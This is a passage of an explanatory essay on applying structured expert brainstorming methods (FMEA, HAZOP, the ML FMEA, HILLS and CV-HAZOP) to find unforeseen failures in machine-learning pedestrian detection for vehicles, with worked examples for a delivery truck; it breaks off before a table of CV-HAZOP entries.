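# Structured expert brainstorming to find unforeseen failures in machine-learning perception, and its limits

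## What an unknown unknown is in machine perception

In structured expert brainstorming, a family of safety-engineering methods, a mixed group of specialists goes through a system piece by piece with a fixed set of prompts and writes down what could go wrong at each piece. Chemical engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. More recently, engineers have applied these methods to machine-learning perception, the part of a robot or vehicle that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of its surroundings. They hope the group will think of unknown unknowns, which are failures the developers never listed.

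### How a pedestrian detector is made

Suppose a delivery truck brakes automatically for people in its path. A camera behind the windscreen takes many pictures a second, and for each picture the perception system returns a set of boxes, each with a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The truck slows down if a pedestrian box ahead of it scores above a threshold the engineers chose. A low threshold will make the truck brake for shadows and posters, while a high one will make it miss people.

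Developers train a perception model to recognize pedestrians from labeled pictures instead of programming a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. They collect pictures from the road, and annotators draw a box around each object and give it a class, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes mostly agree with the annotators'. The developers check the model on pictures they kept out of training, install it, and later retrain it with new data. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the truck-automation company Torc, divides this work into eleven steps.

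Mistakes can enter at any stage. If an annotator forgets to box a person, the training algorithm treats that person as background. The National Academies also point out that learned models make more errors in uncommon situations and pick up accidental patterns. For example, developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear.

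More data helps, but even a large driving dataset can contain few examples of some groups of people. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how deep learning for vehicles depends on vast amounts of driving data, usually with detailed labels. nuScenes is one of the most widely used public collections, with scenes from two continents. A summary of its contents, *data card nuScenes*, lists 208,240 boxes around adult pedestrians and 2,066 around children, a ratio of about a hundred to one. A detector could do badly on children and still get a good average score on data like that. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* similarly imagines an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. Because its errors are not random, its average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects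 them.

### Why nobody can fully specify "pedestrian"

In ordinary safety engineering, someone writes down what a component must do, and someone else checks that it does. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that when the component is a learned model, the training set takes the place of this specification and is necessarily incomplete. (ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems.) Following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they add that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". "Pedestrian" is a human category, and people seem to learn such categories partly from examples, because rules don't fully capture them.

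The written definitions in driving datasets illustrate this. *Mixed Signals* (2025) defines pedestrians as "Individuals traveling on foot" and adds that the class includes people walking or running. This does not make clear whether to include a man asleep on the kerb, a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van, or a woman in a wheelchair. Annotators may decide such cases differently, and their decisions go into the training data. Dataset builders also decide what to leave out. In the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), a conversion table maps adults to the benchmark's class "pedestrian", but maps animals, debris and objects that people push or pull to "void", meaning that the benchmark has no class for them.

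Partial rules are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, engineers can use that limit to throw out false detections. The rule can't help when the detector misses a real person, and it might wrongly reject a street performer on stilts.

Salay and colleagues argue that a learned component, like most other software, has only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. For the truck, this covers a few cases: no box where there is a person, a box where there is nobody, or a box that is late or in the wrong place. A team can list these in five minutes, but the list of circumstances in which each one happens has no natural end, and a developer needs to know the circumstances to collect the right data or add the right sensor. The National Academies note that it is not feasible to collect data for every camera image in combination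 with every lidar scan. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input "between" training examples will get a response "between" their labels, which some learning algorithms have trouble meeting. New kinds of objects also keep appearing after the developers have collected their data.

### Triggering conditions and the four areas of ISO 21448

A truck can fail to brake for a person even when every part works as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover this, so the International Organization for Standardization published a companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its introduction lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly as one cause of hazards in fault-free systems, and describes such causes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

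The central term is the triggering condition, which ISO (2022) defines as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to catch foreseeable misuse. In the standard's example, an automatic emergency brake on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The triggering condition is the circumstance that led to the confusion. ISO classes the low accuracy of the perception separately, as a performance insufficiency. Several conditions can also build up gradually before anything happens.

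Either one can be unknown while the other is known. The truck's developers may know that their camera handles glare poorly but not foresee that a glass office block on the delivery route reflects the evening sun straight into the lens.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. With invented examples for the truck, they look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
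|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight. The detector finds her in every test. | A pedestrian walks with the low sun behind him. The team has measured how often the detector misses him. |
| **Unknown** | A man crosses in a bear costume. Nobody has considered costumes, but the detector finds him. | Two movers carry a tall mirror across the road. Nobody has considered mirrors, and the detector returns no box. |

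ISO's 2021 draft of the standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, labels known hazardous scenarios Area 2 and unknown hazardous scenarios Area 3, which contains the unknown unknowns that matter for safety. According to *What is SOTIF*, by the engineering-software vendor Ansys (the acronym stands for the standard's title), the priority is to discover Area 3 scenarios so that they become known. Discovery alone doesn't make anyone safer, since mentioning the mirror moves it from Area 3 to Area 2 but doesn't make the truck brake.

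*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, describes the goal as proving that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. This does not require showing that Area 3 is empty, which would be impossible. Developers work towards the goal through expert analysis, testing and monitoring of vehicles in service.

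### A second meaning in machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers use "unknown unknown" more narrowly, for an error that a model makes with high confidence. They reason that users can treat a low score as a warning but get no warning when a wrong answer has a score of 0.98.

The narrow sense and the engineering sense overlap, but some failures fit only one of them. If the truck's detector gives a life-size advertising figure at a bus stop a score of 0.97, that is a confident error, but it isn't unknown to a team that has a folder full of such figures. If the person behind the mirror gets a score of 0.3, below the threshold for braking, the model's confidence is low, as it should be, but the failure still surprises everyone. From here on, the term has the engineering sense of a failure, or a condition that causes one, that the people responsible have not thought of.

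### Unknown to whom?

ISO notes that an insufficiency can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". This specifies the time but not whose knowledge counts, which matters a great deal for expert brainstorming because the method depends on what the participants know. A useful working distinction separates three situations.

**Unspoken.** Someone in the room knows of the problem but has not mentioned it. For years, a driver may have seen warehouse workers come out from behind the truck bent double over a pallet jack. No one has asked her about postures, and she assumes the engineers have already accounted for them. The right question, or a turn to speak, is enough to bring out this kind of knowledge.

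**Not yet deduced.** Nobody has thought of the problem, but it follows from things the team knows. One engineer knows that the camera sits high in the cab. Another knows that the training pictures come from passenger cars and contain few children. Together, these facts imply that the training data include hardly any views from steeply above of a child standing close to the bumper. The team could have worked this out at any time if they had had a reason to combine the facts.

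A problem is **out of reach** when the team can't infer it from anything it knows. Suppose people cast a shadow at their feet in nearly all the training pictures, and the detector has come to depend on the shadow. It then misses people on a steel loading ramp where shadows don't show. The team may know that models pick up accidental regularities, as with the bears and the snow, but that gives it no more reason to suspect shadows than shoes or kerbstones. Somebody has to run the detector on the ramp or search its errors to find the problem.

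The borders between these situations are not sharp. Inviting a colleague who has debugged a shadow problem on another vehicle would move the ramp from out of reach to unspoken. Hindsight also blurs them, because after an accident almost any cause looks like something the team could have deduced. The distinction is still worth keeping because a fixed set of prompts can plausibly help with the first two situations, but it is hard to see how it could produce a fact that none of the participants knows.

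### FMEA and HAZOP

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is usually traced to American military reliability work of the late 1940s. A team goes through the system's components one at a time and asks how each can fail and what would follow. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) stresses that the team should be cross-professional. The worksheet has one row per failure mode. For the truck, a row might record that glare causes the pedestrian detector to draw no box for a person ahead, so the truck does not brake. It would also record that a radar echo without a matching box can reveal the failure, and that the remedy is to brake on the radar echo alone. The team then scores severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the scores to get the risk priority number. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) explains that a high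 detection score means the failure is hard to notice. Scores of 9, 4 and 6 give 216, but a colleague who rates detection at 8 gets 288. Such differences are one reason for the complaints of subjectivity in the literature that *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews. In a process FMEA, the rows cover steps of work, such as labelling, instead of components.

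The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry, where Lawley described it in 1974. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the team as specialists with deep experience of operations, maintenance and engineering design. The team divides the system into elements, picks the parameters of each, and combines every parameter with a list of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) gives the classic examples, where "more" applied to temperature means a temperature that is too high and "reverse" applied to flow means a product running backwards. A worksheet records the guide word, the element, the deviation, its possible causes and consequences, existing safeguards and required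 actions. Applied to the truck's detector, "part of" might suggest a box around only a person's legs, and "late" a box that arrives after the braking point. Some combinations make no sense, and there are many to get through. For a robotic walking aid, Guiochet counts 54 possible deviations in the single task of helping a patient to stand up.

Both methods have weaknesses that matter for perception. The software company itemis warns that a classical FMEA does not reveal hazards without a clear fault, and the glass office block is such a hazard. A team can get round this by treating "misses a person" as a failure mode whatever the cause, but the analysis then depends heavily on how finely the team divides the causes. The deliberately simplified example in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to a hardware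 failure, an unstable model and an "improper input". The mirror, the glare and the pallet jack would all be recorded as "improper input", and the sheet would look complete. The encyclopedia article *Failure mode and effects analysis* also lists a common ground rule that only one failure mode exists at a time, which does not encourage teams to combine the high camera with the missing children.

Claims about completeness differ accordingly. The scope note of SAE International's 2026 standard, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, says that clear linkages ensure "that no potential failure mode is overlooked". This is hard to believe for a learned detector, unless failure modes are defined as coarsely as "wrong output". Guiochet states that no single technique, including his own, can find all hazards. *Planning for Mistakes* likewise offers no guarantee of completeness for either method,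 but recommends both as better than no analysis or an unstructured brainstorm. That may well be right, but it is a judgement, and the chapter reports no experiment to support it.

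## Failure analysis of each pipeline step: the ML FMEA

If a team runs an FMEA on the pedestrian detector as a component, many of the failures it finds can end up in one row called "improper input". The team can get more specific rows by analysing the steps that produced the detector, which were requesting pictures, collecting them, cleaning them and running a training program. Each step can go wrong in ways that someone on the team has probably seen before. *Introducing the ML FMEA* turns this idea into a process FMEA for machine learning. Five of its six authors work at Torc, and the sixth, Bodo Seifert, works at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

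The ML FMEA was meant to fill a gap in the safety standards. ISO 21448 calls for an analysis of how developers train a model, and UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for acceptable training data. ISO TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, lists an FMEA "at the process level" among its methods but gives little guidance on how to do one. According to the paper, all of these documents require developers to make machine learning safe but don't prescribe specific techniques.

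Paul Schmitt, the lead author, explained the method's premise at a public session in June 2025. He described the model as an output of the process and reasoned that a quality process will give a quality model (Torc, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, transcript). Car factories apply the same reasoning to wheels. If workers fit the right bolts and tighten them correctly, the wheel stays on, and nobody has to study each wheel.

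The premise is weaker for a learned model. Even if a team requests sensible pictures, labels every person in them and trains the detector without mistakes, the detector may still learn to rely on the shadows at people's feet. A process FMEA can find mistakes in these steps, but this kind of failure can occur without any.

### The eleven steps

A team of engineers and others involved in the work goes through the pipeline in order and fills in FMEA rows for each step. The table gives one failure from the paper for each step, in shortened form.

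| Step | A failure the paper lists | Its mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Requests take so long that the data are outdated, for instance from another season | Limit each request by place, season, time of day or weather |
| 2. Collect data | The dataset is incomplete | Sample widely, including rare events |
| 3. Ingest data | Data are incomplete or inaccurate after import | Automate the import |
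| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data get into training | Check the structure of the data against a fixed definition |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardize the cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The model fits the training data too closely | Train and test on different subsets in turn |
| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs make the model complex and less accurate | Remove them |
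| 8. Analyze model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Poor monitoring hides a decline in performance | Log predictions and set up alerts |
| 10. Validate model | The test data do not represent real use | Test in the real world |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Nobody notices that conditions have drifted | Monitor for changes in the data |

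The team deploys the model in step 9, before validating it in step 10. In Torc's session, Schmitt explained that deployment here means moving the model from cloud computers to the vehicle's processor, which has much less memory and computing power. Engineers have to reshape the model to fit, which in effect produces a new model, so they need to check that it still works before it goes out on the road.

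The paper lists 37 potential failures, three to six per step. Most will be familiar to anyone who has trained a model. According to the paper, machine-learning experts typically know the mitigations already but apply them when a model performs poorly. With the FMEA, a team considers mitigations in advance and for the whole pipeline at once.

*Introducing the ML FMEA* is more specific about sensors. Camera, radar and lidar data may not line up in time. If the delivery truck moves at 20 metres a second and a lidar scan is a tenth of a second late, a parked car in the scan will be two metres away from where the camera shows it. Suppliers also update the sensors' built-in software during development, so data from spring and autumn may come in different formats. Dust or moisture on a lens can distort the pictures for a whole day of collection. The authors suggest comparing sensors with one another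 and with earlier recordings to catch these problems. The list is helpful here because a perception engineer who has never worked with the data-collection crew might well not think of a dirty lens.

### The worksheet and its guide words

The paper's worksheet has twelve columns. Four of them hold the pipeline step, the failure mode of the model, its potential causes in the pipeline, and the current best practice or control. The other eight are the same as in an ordinary process FMEA: guide words, effect on the higher-level system or customer, severity, occurrence, detection, risk priority number, recommended actions, and owner. The authors have already filled in the first four columns in a publicly downloadable template. A team that uses it adds the scores, the effects on its own product, and the actions it will take.

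For step 5, preprocessing, the paper prints three sample rows. They share one failure mode, insufficient data preprocessing, and differ in guide word, cause and mitigation:

| Guide word | Cause | Mitigation in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Poor handling of missing values | Standardize data cleaning procedures |
| Incorrect | Incorrect normalization or scaling | Automate feature engineering |
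| Too little | Inadequate feature engineering | Document transformations |

The "missing" row makes sense, but a team has to decide what it means for sensor data. A missing value might be a camera image that never arrived or a stretch of a recording with no lidar data. If one engineer deletes those moments and another fills them with the previous scan, the training data will be inconsistent, and a shared procedure prevents that.

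In the "incorrect" row, the mitigation is to automate feature engineering, which means deciding which quantities to compute from the raw data as inputs to the model. This does not fit the cause. Many cameras record the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and engineers often divide by 255 so that the model gets numbers between 0 and 1. If the training program does this and the program on the truck does not, the detector receives numbers as high as 255 instead of 1, and its boxes may be worthless. Automating feature engineering would not restore the missing division.

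The "too little" row has the same problem. Fully documenting how the engineers computed inadequate features will not improve them. The paper's example of this mitigation, LidarAugment, is a useful technique for altering lidar data to make training examples more varied, but it isn't documentation.

Swapping the two mitigations would fix both rows. Automated tools can suggest features that the engineers overlooked, and a record of every transformation would help someone notice that the truck's program skips the division. Perhaps the entries were shifted by one row.

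Step 6 has a similar mismatch. The mitigation for choosing the wrong algorithm is to optimize the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts after each error. No setting will make an unsuitable type of model suitable. In Torc's session, Schmitt had better suggestions for this failure. The team can make sure it understands the problem, write down what kind of data it has, or train two or three types of model in the same way and compare them.

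The guide words are also less useful here than in a HAZOP, where they help suggest the deviation itself. In the sample rows, three guide words lead to the same failure mode and mainly sort its causes. *Introducing the ML FMEA* reports that failure modes across the pipeline fall into data issues, model limitations and deployment limitations, and mentions a plan to evaluate these categories as guide words. They seem too broad for this purpose, since "data issue" is unlikely to make anyone think of a pedestrian standing behind a parked car.

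### A worked row for half-hidden pedestrians

Suppose the labelling instructions for the truck's training images say "draw a box around every pedestrian" and don't mention partly hidden people. A woman stands between two parked cars, and the camera shows only her head and shoulders above a bonnet. Some annotators box her, but most are in a hurry and skip her. The model therefore learns to ignore heads and shoulders above bonnets. Months later, a man steps out from between two parked vans. The model doesn't detect him until his whole body is visible, and by then the truck is too close to stop.

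The team might record this as follows. The row is an illustration, and all of its scores are invented.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 5. Preprocess data (the nearest of the eleven) |
| Guide word | Missing |
| Failure mode | The detector treats half-hidden people as background |
| Cause | Annotators skip people when a vehicle covers part of the body |
| Effect on the truck | It does not brake for a person stepping out between parked vehicles |
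| Current control | A second annotator checks one picture in a hundred, with the same instructions |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | 4 |
| Detection | 7 |
| Risk priority number | 10 × 4 × 7 = 280 |
| Recommended actions | Require a box around any visible part of a person. Relabel the pictures that contain parked vehicles. Measure separately how often the detector misses half-hidden people. |
| Owner | Head of labelling |

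The detection score is high because the usual tests would not reveal the problem. If the same annotators also skipped half-hidden people in the test pictures, a detector that misses the woman is scored as correct, and a better detector that finds her would be penalized for a false alarm. The second annotator, who follows the same instructions, does not help much either.

In Torc's session, Schmitt said that severity scores come from the FMEA of the larger system. The truck-level analysis assigns a 10 to hitting a pedestrian, so the row about annotators also gets a 10. The score should not depend on how serious the labelling department thinks a missing box is.

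The team uses the product to decide what to do first. If a row about dropped lidar messages has scores of 6, 5 and 2, its risk priority number is 60, so the team deals with the row about half-hidden people before it. The recommended actions then change the scores. For the half-hidden people, a separate measurement on relabelled pictures might lower the detection score from 7 to 3, which gives 10 × 4 × 3 = 120. Clearer instructions might then lower occurrence from 4 to 2, which gives 60. Severity stays at 10 because none of this makes a collision less harmful. For rows with a high number, *Introducing the ML FMEA* also calls for a safety engineer to plan how to detect the failure and respond to it so that the vehicle stays safe. For example, the truck could drive slowly past parked vehicles whether or not the detector reports anyone.

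The 4 for occurrence is harder to interpret. It may refer to how often annotators skip half-hidden people. If they do so in nearly every batch of pictures, that would justify a 9 and a risk priority number of 630. Or it may refer to how often the truck will miss someone between parked vehicles, which could be a 2 and give 140. Both readings are reasonable, so two careful people could fill in the same row and get risk priority numbers that differ by a factor of more than four. Critics have other objections to the risk priority number, but this problem arises when people assign the scores, before they multiply them.

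*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* notes that assessments based on data are preferable to estimates. In this case the data would be easy to get. Somebody could take a thousand pictures with parked cars, carefully mark every visible person, and count how many the annotators had skipped.

### The pre-filled template as help and anchor

Schmitt said in Torc's session that he and his co-authors filled in the template by listing every failure mode and then every cause they could think of for each step. They then looked for at least one mitigation per cause and sometimes found five or seven. The template is therefore the result of brainstorming by a handful of experts, most of them from one truck company.

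This is useful to a team that has no such experts. A start-up that builds warehouse robots can begin with the template instead of an empty page, and will be reminded of sensor timing and rollback (returning to an earlier version of the software if the new one performs badly). *Introducing the ML FMEA* suggests consulting the template after a failure in the field to check whether the team neglected a known cause, then updating it with what the team learned. Torc has published the template openly and invites others to adapt it. Schmitt said each industry, and even each company, probably has its own pipeline.

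The template may also help people talk to each other. Schmitt has often heard machine-learning developers and safety assessors talk past one another, and in an article by Torc he calls a shared language his favourite benefit. This could matter for the half-hidden pedestrians, because the annotators know they skip them and the truck drivers know that people step out from between vans, but the two groups may never have met. The shared language won't help if the labelling contractor isn't invited to the meeting, because nobody there will know what the annotators do.

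The drawback of a filled-in template is that it looks complete. A team can spend its time deciding which of the listed failures apply, rather than thinking of failures itself as it would have to if the row for data collection were empty. Experiments in other fields, covered in a later section, suggest that people given a partial list tend to underestimate what is missing from it.

Some of the printed rows are also as broad as "improper input". A team can mark "incomplete or insufficient data" as done without mentioning any specific group, such as children or wheelchair users. The listed mitigation is to sample diversely, "especially edge cases and rare events", but the team must first know which rare events to look for, which is the hard part. The row is a good prompt if somebody makes the team answer "insufficient for whom?" instead of just copying the mitigation into its report.

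The ML FMEA template is recommended as a checklist "to ensure that no critical steps were missed", but it can only catch missed steps that it lists. A team could keep most of the benefit by writing down its own failures for each step before opening the template. The template's rows would then fill gaps in the team's list without determining what goes on it. This takes an extra hour or two per step and also produces a record of the failures that the team thought of and the template lacks.

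### The question about unknown unknowns

The moderator estimated that more than 500 people joined the public session on 11 June 2025. The first audience question was how the method ensures coverage of unknown unknowns, especially in machine-learning perception systems.

The transcript attributes the answer to Seifert, although its speaker labels seem unreliable in places. He related the question to Area 3 of ISO 21448, the unknown hazardous scenarios, and said that the technique is not presented as a "silver bullet" for all of them. It gives a team of experts a formal way to examine each step, brainstorm what could go wrong, and work out how a defect in the process could show up when the model is running. He said that this can bring out some of the unknown unknowns and that it is one tool among many.

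This modest answer seems about right for problems that are unspoken or not yet deduced. A team can fairly quickly list the ways annotators make mistakes. Tracing a mistake to its effect on the road is harder, because the team has to imagine all the situations in which the mistake would matter, and there is no worksheet for those. If annotators skip half-hidden people, for example, the system could miss the man between the vans, but also a child behind a hedge or a cyclist behind a bus shelter.

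Another participant, Axel Gern, said that the hazards ISO 21448 covers, such as model hallucinations, were missing. The reply, attributed to Krzysztof Pennar of Torc, was that the industry increasingly treats AI safety as a separate field from that standard. Engineers first use a method like the ML FMEA on the learned component and then look for triggering conditions in the whole vehicle. By that point, he argued, the remaining unknown unknowns should already be "really minimized". This is a much stronger claim than Seifert's, and Pennar offered no evidence for it. Removing process mistakes should leave fewer hazards for the vehicle-level analysis, but some hazards, such as evening sun reflected off a glass office block, don't come from process mistakes.

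Pennar's example was more convincing than his general claim. When an analysis of the whole vehicle finds that the perception fails in some condition, engineers may recommend better training data. That could be the wrong remedy, because the company may already have the right pictures but with systematic errors in the labels. Going through the pipeline step by step could uncover those errors. For the truck, it would save the developers from buying another million pictures of parked cars and having annotators skip the same kinds of people again. But here the engineers already know of a failure and use the method to find its cause, which is easier than thinking of a failure that nobody has seen.

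The speakers also said that teams using the method still have to do a formal hazard and risk analysis of the whole product. One speaker said that, as a safety assessor, he would not be happy with a team that skipped it. The FMEA also does not determine how strict the controls have to be, because that depends on the system's safety goals. Schmitt described the paper as conceptual and said that Torc had spent the past several months trying the method on a real model.

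### The missing labelling step and the 2026 version

None of the eleven steps covers labelling. *Introducing the ML FMEA* mentions correcting faulty labels once, as a health care example under missing values. Labelling is among the most important steps for a pedestrian detector, because the labelled boxes are the nearest thing it has to a specification. A team following the template would go from validating the data to preprocessing them, with no particular reason to ask how annotators treat a woman behind a car bonnet. The worked row above is under preprocessing only because the template has no labelling step.

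The people who designed the prompts knew about labelling errors, but the prompts did not cover them. Pennar gave an example of such an error while explaining how going through the pipeline step by step would reveal it, yet the pipeline under discussion had no step for labelling errors. Filling in more rows would not have revealed this gap. To find it, somebody had to compare the list of steps with the work that people actually do, for example by asking an annotator to describe an ordinary day.

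The next version of the method, in *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), fills this gap with a step for constructing "ground truth or reward signals". Ground truth means the labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. A reward signal plays a similar role for a robot that learns by trial and error. It is a number that is higher when the robot does what its developers want. The new step is "Step 5", which suggests that it comes after data validation. Failures involving the half-hidden people can now be recorded in the worksheet under this step.

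The other addition is a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system before it looks at any data. In the first version, a clear problem definition was a mitigation in step 1, and the hazard analysis took place outside the worksheet. The delivery company might use Step Zero to decide that its truck has to detect people of any height and posture, including those within a metre of the bumper, and that missing one gets a severity of 10. The annotators' instructions can then follow from this decision, when they might otherwise depend on what someone at the labelling contractor considers a pedestrian.

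Schmitt and colleagues also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection, to resolve ambiguities that arose when people applied the traditional scores to machine learning. Such criteria ought to settle ambiguities like the double meaning of "occurrence" in the worked row. The paper illustrates the two new steps with applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots, and matches the worksheets to the requirements of five standards and technical documents, including ISO 21448.

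The method changed after people used it, which is a good sign. A year of use led to two new steps, and a second year may well lead to more. For instance, no step in the first list covers a workshop replacing a truck's cracked windscreen with a tinted one, which would darken every later picture from that truck. The monitoring in the last step might reveal the change, but only once the truck is back on the road.

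The abstract of the 2026 paper calls the method "proven" and "practice-driven", but gives no evidence that it finds failures a team would otherwise have missed. It includes no count of newly found failures and no comparison with a team that worked without the worksheet. The 2025 paper has no such figures either, and says that future work has to demonstrate the benefits. To test the method directly, two similar teams could analyse the same detector, one with the template and one with a blank page. The developers could later check both lists against the errors the detector made on the road. Until someone does this, the case for the ML FMEA is that it makes sense and that other industries have long used process FMEAs.

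### HILLS and the links between levels

According to *Introducing the ML FMEA*, none of the methods in its literature review directly connects pipeline steps with specific failure modes and known mitigations. Two earlier works that the paper does not cite come close. *Beyond the ML Model* applied FMEA at three stages in the development of text-to-image models to find social and ethical risks. In 2022, Qi and colleagues published HILLS, a method that adapts HAZOP to machine learning and has included a labelling step from the start.

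HILLS divides a machine into three levels. The system level contains the hardware, the users and the flow of data. The "ML-lifecycle" level contains mostly development steps, such as data collection, labelling and deployment, and resembles the ML FMEA's pipeline. The "inner-ML" level is the inside of the trained model. The team does a separate HAZOP of each level, examining elements called nodes.

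Their example is an underwater robot that has to find a dock and steer into it, with a camera and a standard object detector called YOLO. These are three of the published entries, slightly reworded:

| | System level | ML-lifecycle level | Inner-ML level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Node** | Data flow from camera to classifier | Labelling | Feature extraction |
| **Deviation** | No action | Wrong label | Wrong extraction |
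| **Hazard** | Erratic path | Low prediction accuracy | Loss of image information |
| **Cause** | The sensor briefly delivers no data | A person makes a mistake | Unsuitable settings in one layer |
| **Mitigation** | Acoustic guidance as a second source | Check the labels | Check whether the model needs the layer |

Only the system-level entries are hazards in the ordinary sense, because a wrong label cannot damage a robot by itself. Qi and colleagues therefore call deviations at the other two levels "latent hazards". They took the system-level nodes from a diagram of the robot's workflow. That diagram did not include labelling, so they added it as a separate node at the lifecycle level. The first version of the ML FMEA, which came three years later, could have used this idea.

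They also changed the guide words. In the chemical industry "less" can mean too little water, and here it means too little data. They added new words too, such as "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. "Incapable" looks like the most useful of these for perception. A team that applies it to the labelling of street pictures has to discuss which people an annotator cannot properly box, and the woman behind the bonnet is an obvious candidate. With "wrong", the team would probably discuss typing errors instead.

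The most ambitious part of the method is its attempt to link the levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words. If "no action" appears at the system level and "no localisation" at the lifecycle level, the team should ask whether one causes the other. The team can also link two guide words when one includes the other, as "no" includes "part of". A team working on the truck might connect "no braking" with "part of labels" and so find the problem of the half-hidden people, this time by working back from the accident.

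These links are fragile because they depend on the words people choose. Qi and colleagues admit that this choice is quite subjective and that their procedure works only in the ideal case, when the experts use identical words at both levels. If one engineer writes "incomplete labels" and another writes "no braking", the team may never notice the connection. The paper also doesn't settle which level causes the other. In one passage, the higher level causes a latent hazard below it, which fits a broken camera that leaves the detector without pictures. In another, mistakes in development cause hazards in the whole system, which fits the annotators. The team can learn from a shared word only that there may be a link, and somebody who understands the machine has to work out which way it runs.

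For a more exact analysis, the paper proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes, threats and mitigations. Each point in the diagram has a table that gives the probability of an event for every combination of the things that influence it. Engineers could then calculate how much a new check on the labels lowers the probability of a wrong output. All the numbers in the tables have to come from the system's background and experts' knowledge, so experts who disagree about one occurrence score would have to agree on a whole table of probabilities. The probabilities in the published diagram are only illustrative, and the paper calls the practical use of such networks an open challenge.

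The inner level seems to offer the least. A typical entry lists too few layers as the cause of wrong outputs and adding layers as the mitigation. This may be good advice, but it does not help anyone foresee which people the detector will miss. Nobody can tell from a layer's settings that the model depends on shadows. Qi and colleagues also suggest tools that trace which layers contributed most to a wrong output. These could be more useful, but only after someone has found a wrong output.

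Qi and colleagues let the team leave out the inner level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards higher up. They assume that mitigations are easier at the higher levels, which is often true for the truck because adding a radar is simpler than redesigning a neural network. But a team can't tell whether it has found all the hazards or just run out of ideas. The published nodes also leave a large gap, since they cover the user, the hardware, the data, the labels and the layers of the model, but not the light, the weather or the objects in front of the camera. A team would think of the two movers with their mirror only by chance.

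## Guide words applied to images: CV-HAZOP

In 2015, seven years before HILLS, Zendel, Murschitz and two colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology applied HAZOP to the scene in front of the camera. In *CV-HAZOP*, they tried to list everything in a scene or a camera that can make computer vision fail. Computer vision is the general name for software that extracts information from images, and the truck's pedestrian detector is one example.

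The CV-HAZOP team wanted a list because nobody can test every possible image. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, can take about 10<sup>739,811</sup> different forms. Software testers usually group inputs that the software should handle alike and test one example from each group. This is hard with images because nobody knows how to define mathematically all the images that show "not a car". The team therefore grouped images by what makes them difficult, such as a patch of glare. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger described the aim as selecting the right 100 kilometres for road tests instead of driving a million.

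### The path of the light

CV-HAZOP traces the flow of information, much as a HAZOP of a chemical plant traces the flow of fluid through pipes. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as clear air or fog, and bounces off one or more objects before reaching the observer, which here means the camera. The camera turns the light into digital data, and an algorithm extracts the information the user wants. Information can be lost at every stage. Zendel and colleagues count any circumstance that causes such a loss as a hazard and record it at the stage where it first arises. If fog hides a pedestrian, for example, they record the hazard under the medium, even though the error appears in the algorithm's output.

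CV-HAZOP splits these five stages into seven "locations". A single object and the interactions between several objects are separate locations, and so are the camera's optics and its electronics. Altogether, 52 parameters describe the seven locations. Five of them describe the medium: its transparency, its spectrum (roughly, its colour), its texture, wave properties such as polarization, and any particles in it.

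The team then chose 17 guide words. It kept seven standard ones, such as "no", "more" and "part of", and added five for space and five for time. "Spatial periodic" stands for a regular pattern, such as a fence with identical bars, and "where else" stands for an unexpected place or direction. Some additions are pairs of opposites, such as "faster/slower", and each pair counts as one guide word. Applying the 17 guide words to 52 parameters gives 884 combinations.

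### How a combination becomes an entry

One combination consists of the location "objects", the parameter "reflectance" and the guide word "close". Someone has to think of a situation that these words could describe. The published answer is a reflecting object that is closer to the camera than expected, which makes the reflections larger than expected, and the algorithm may mistake the mirrored scene for the real one. This is very nearly the case of the two movers with their mirror, and the prompt leads almost directly to that case.

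Four of the published entries, slightly reworded, look like this. The last column applies them to the delivery truck and is an illustration.

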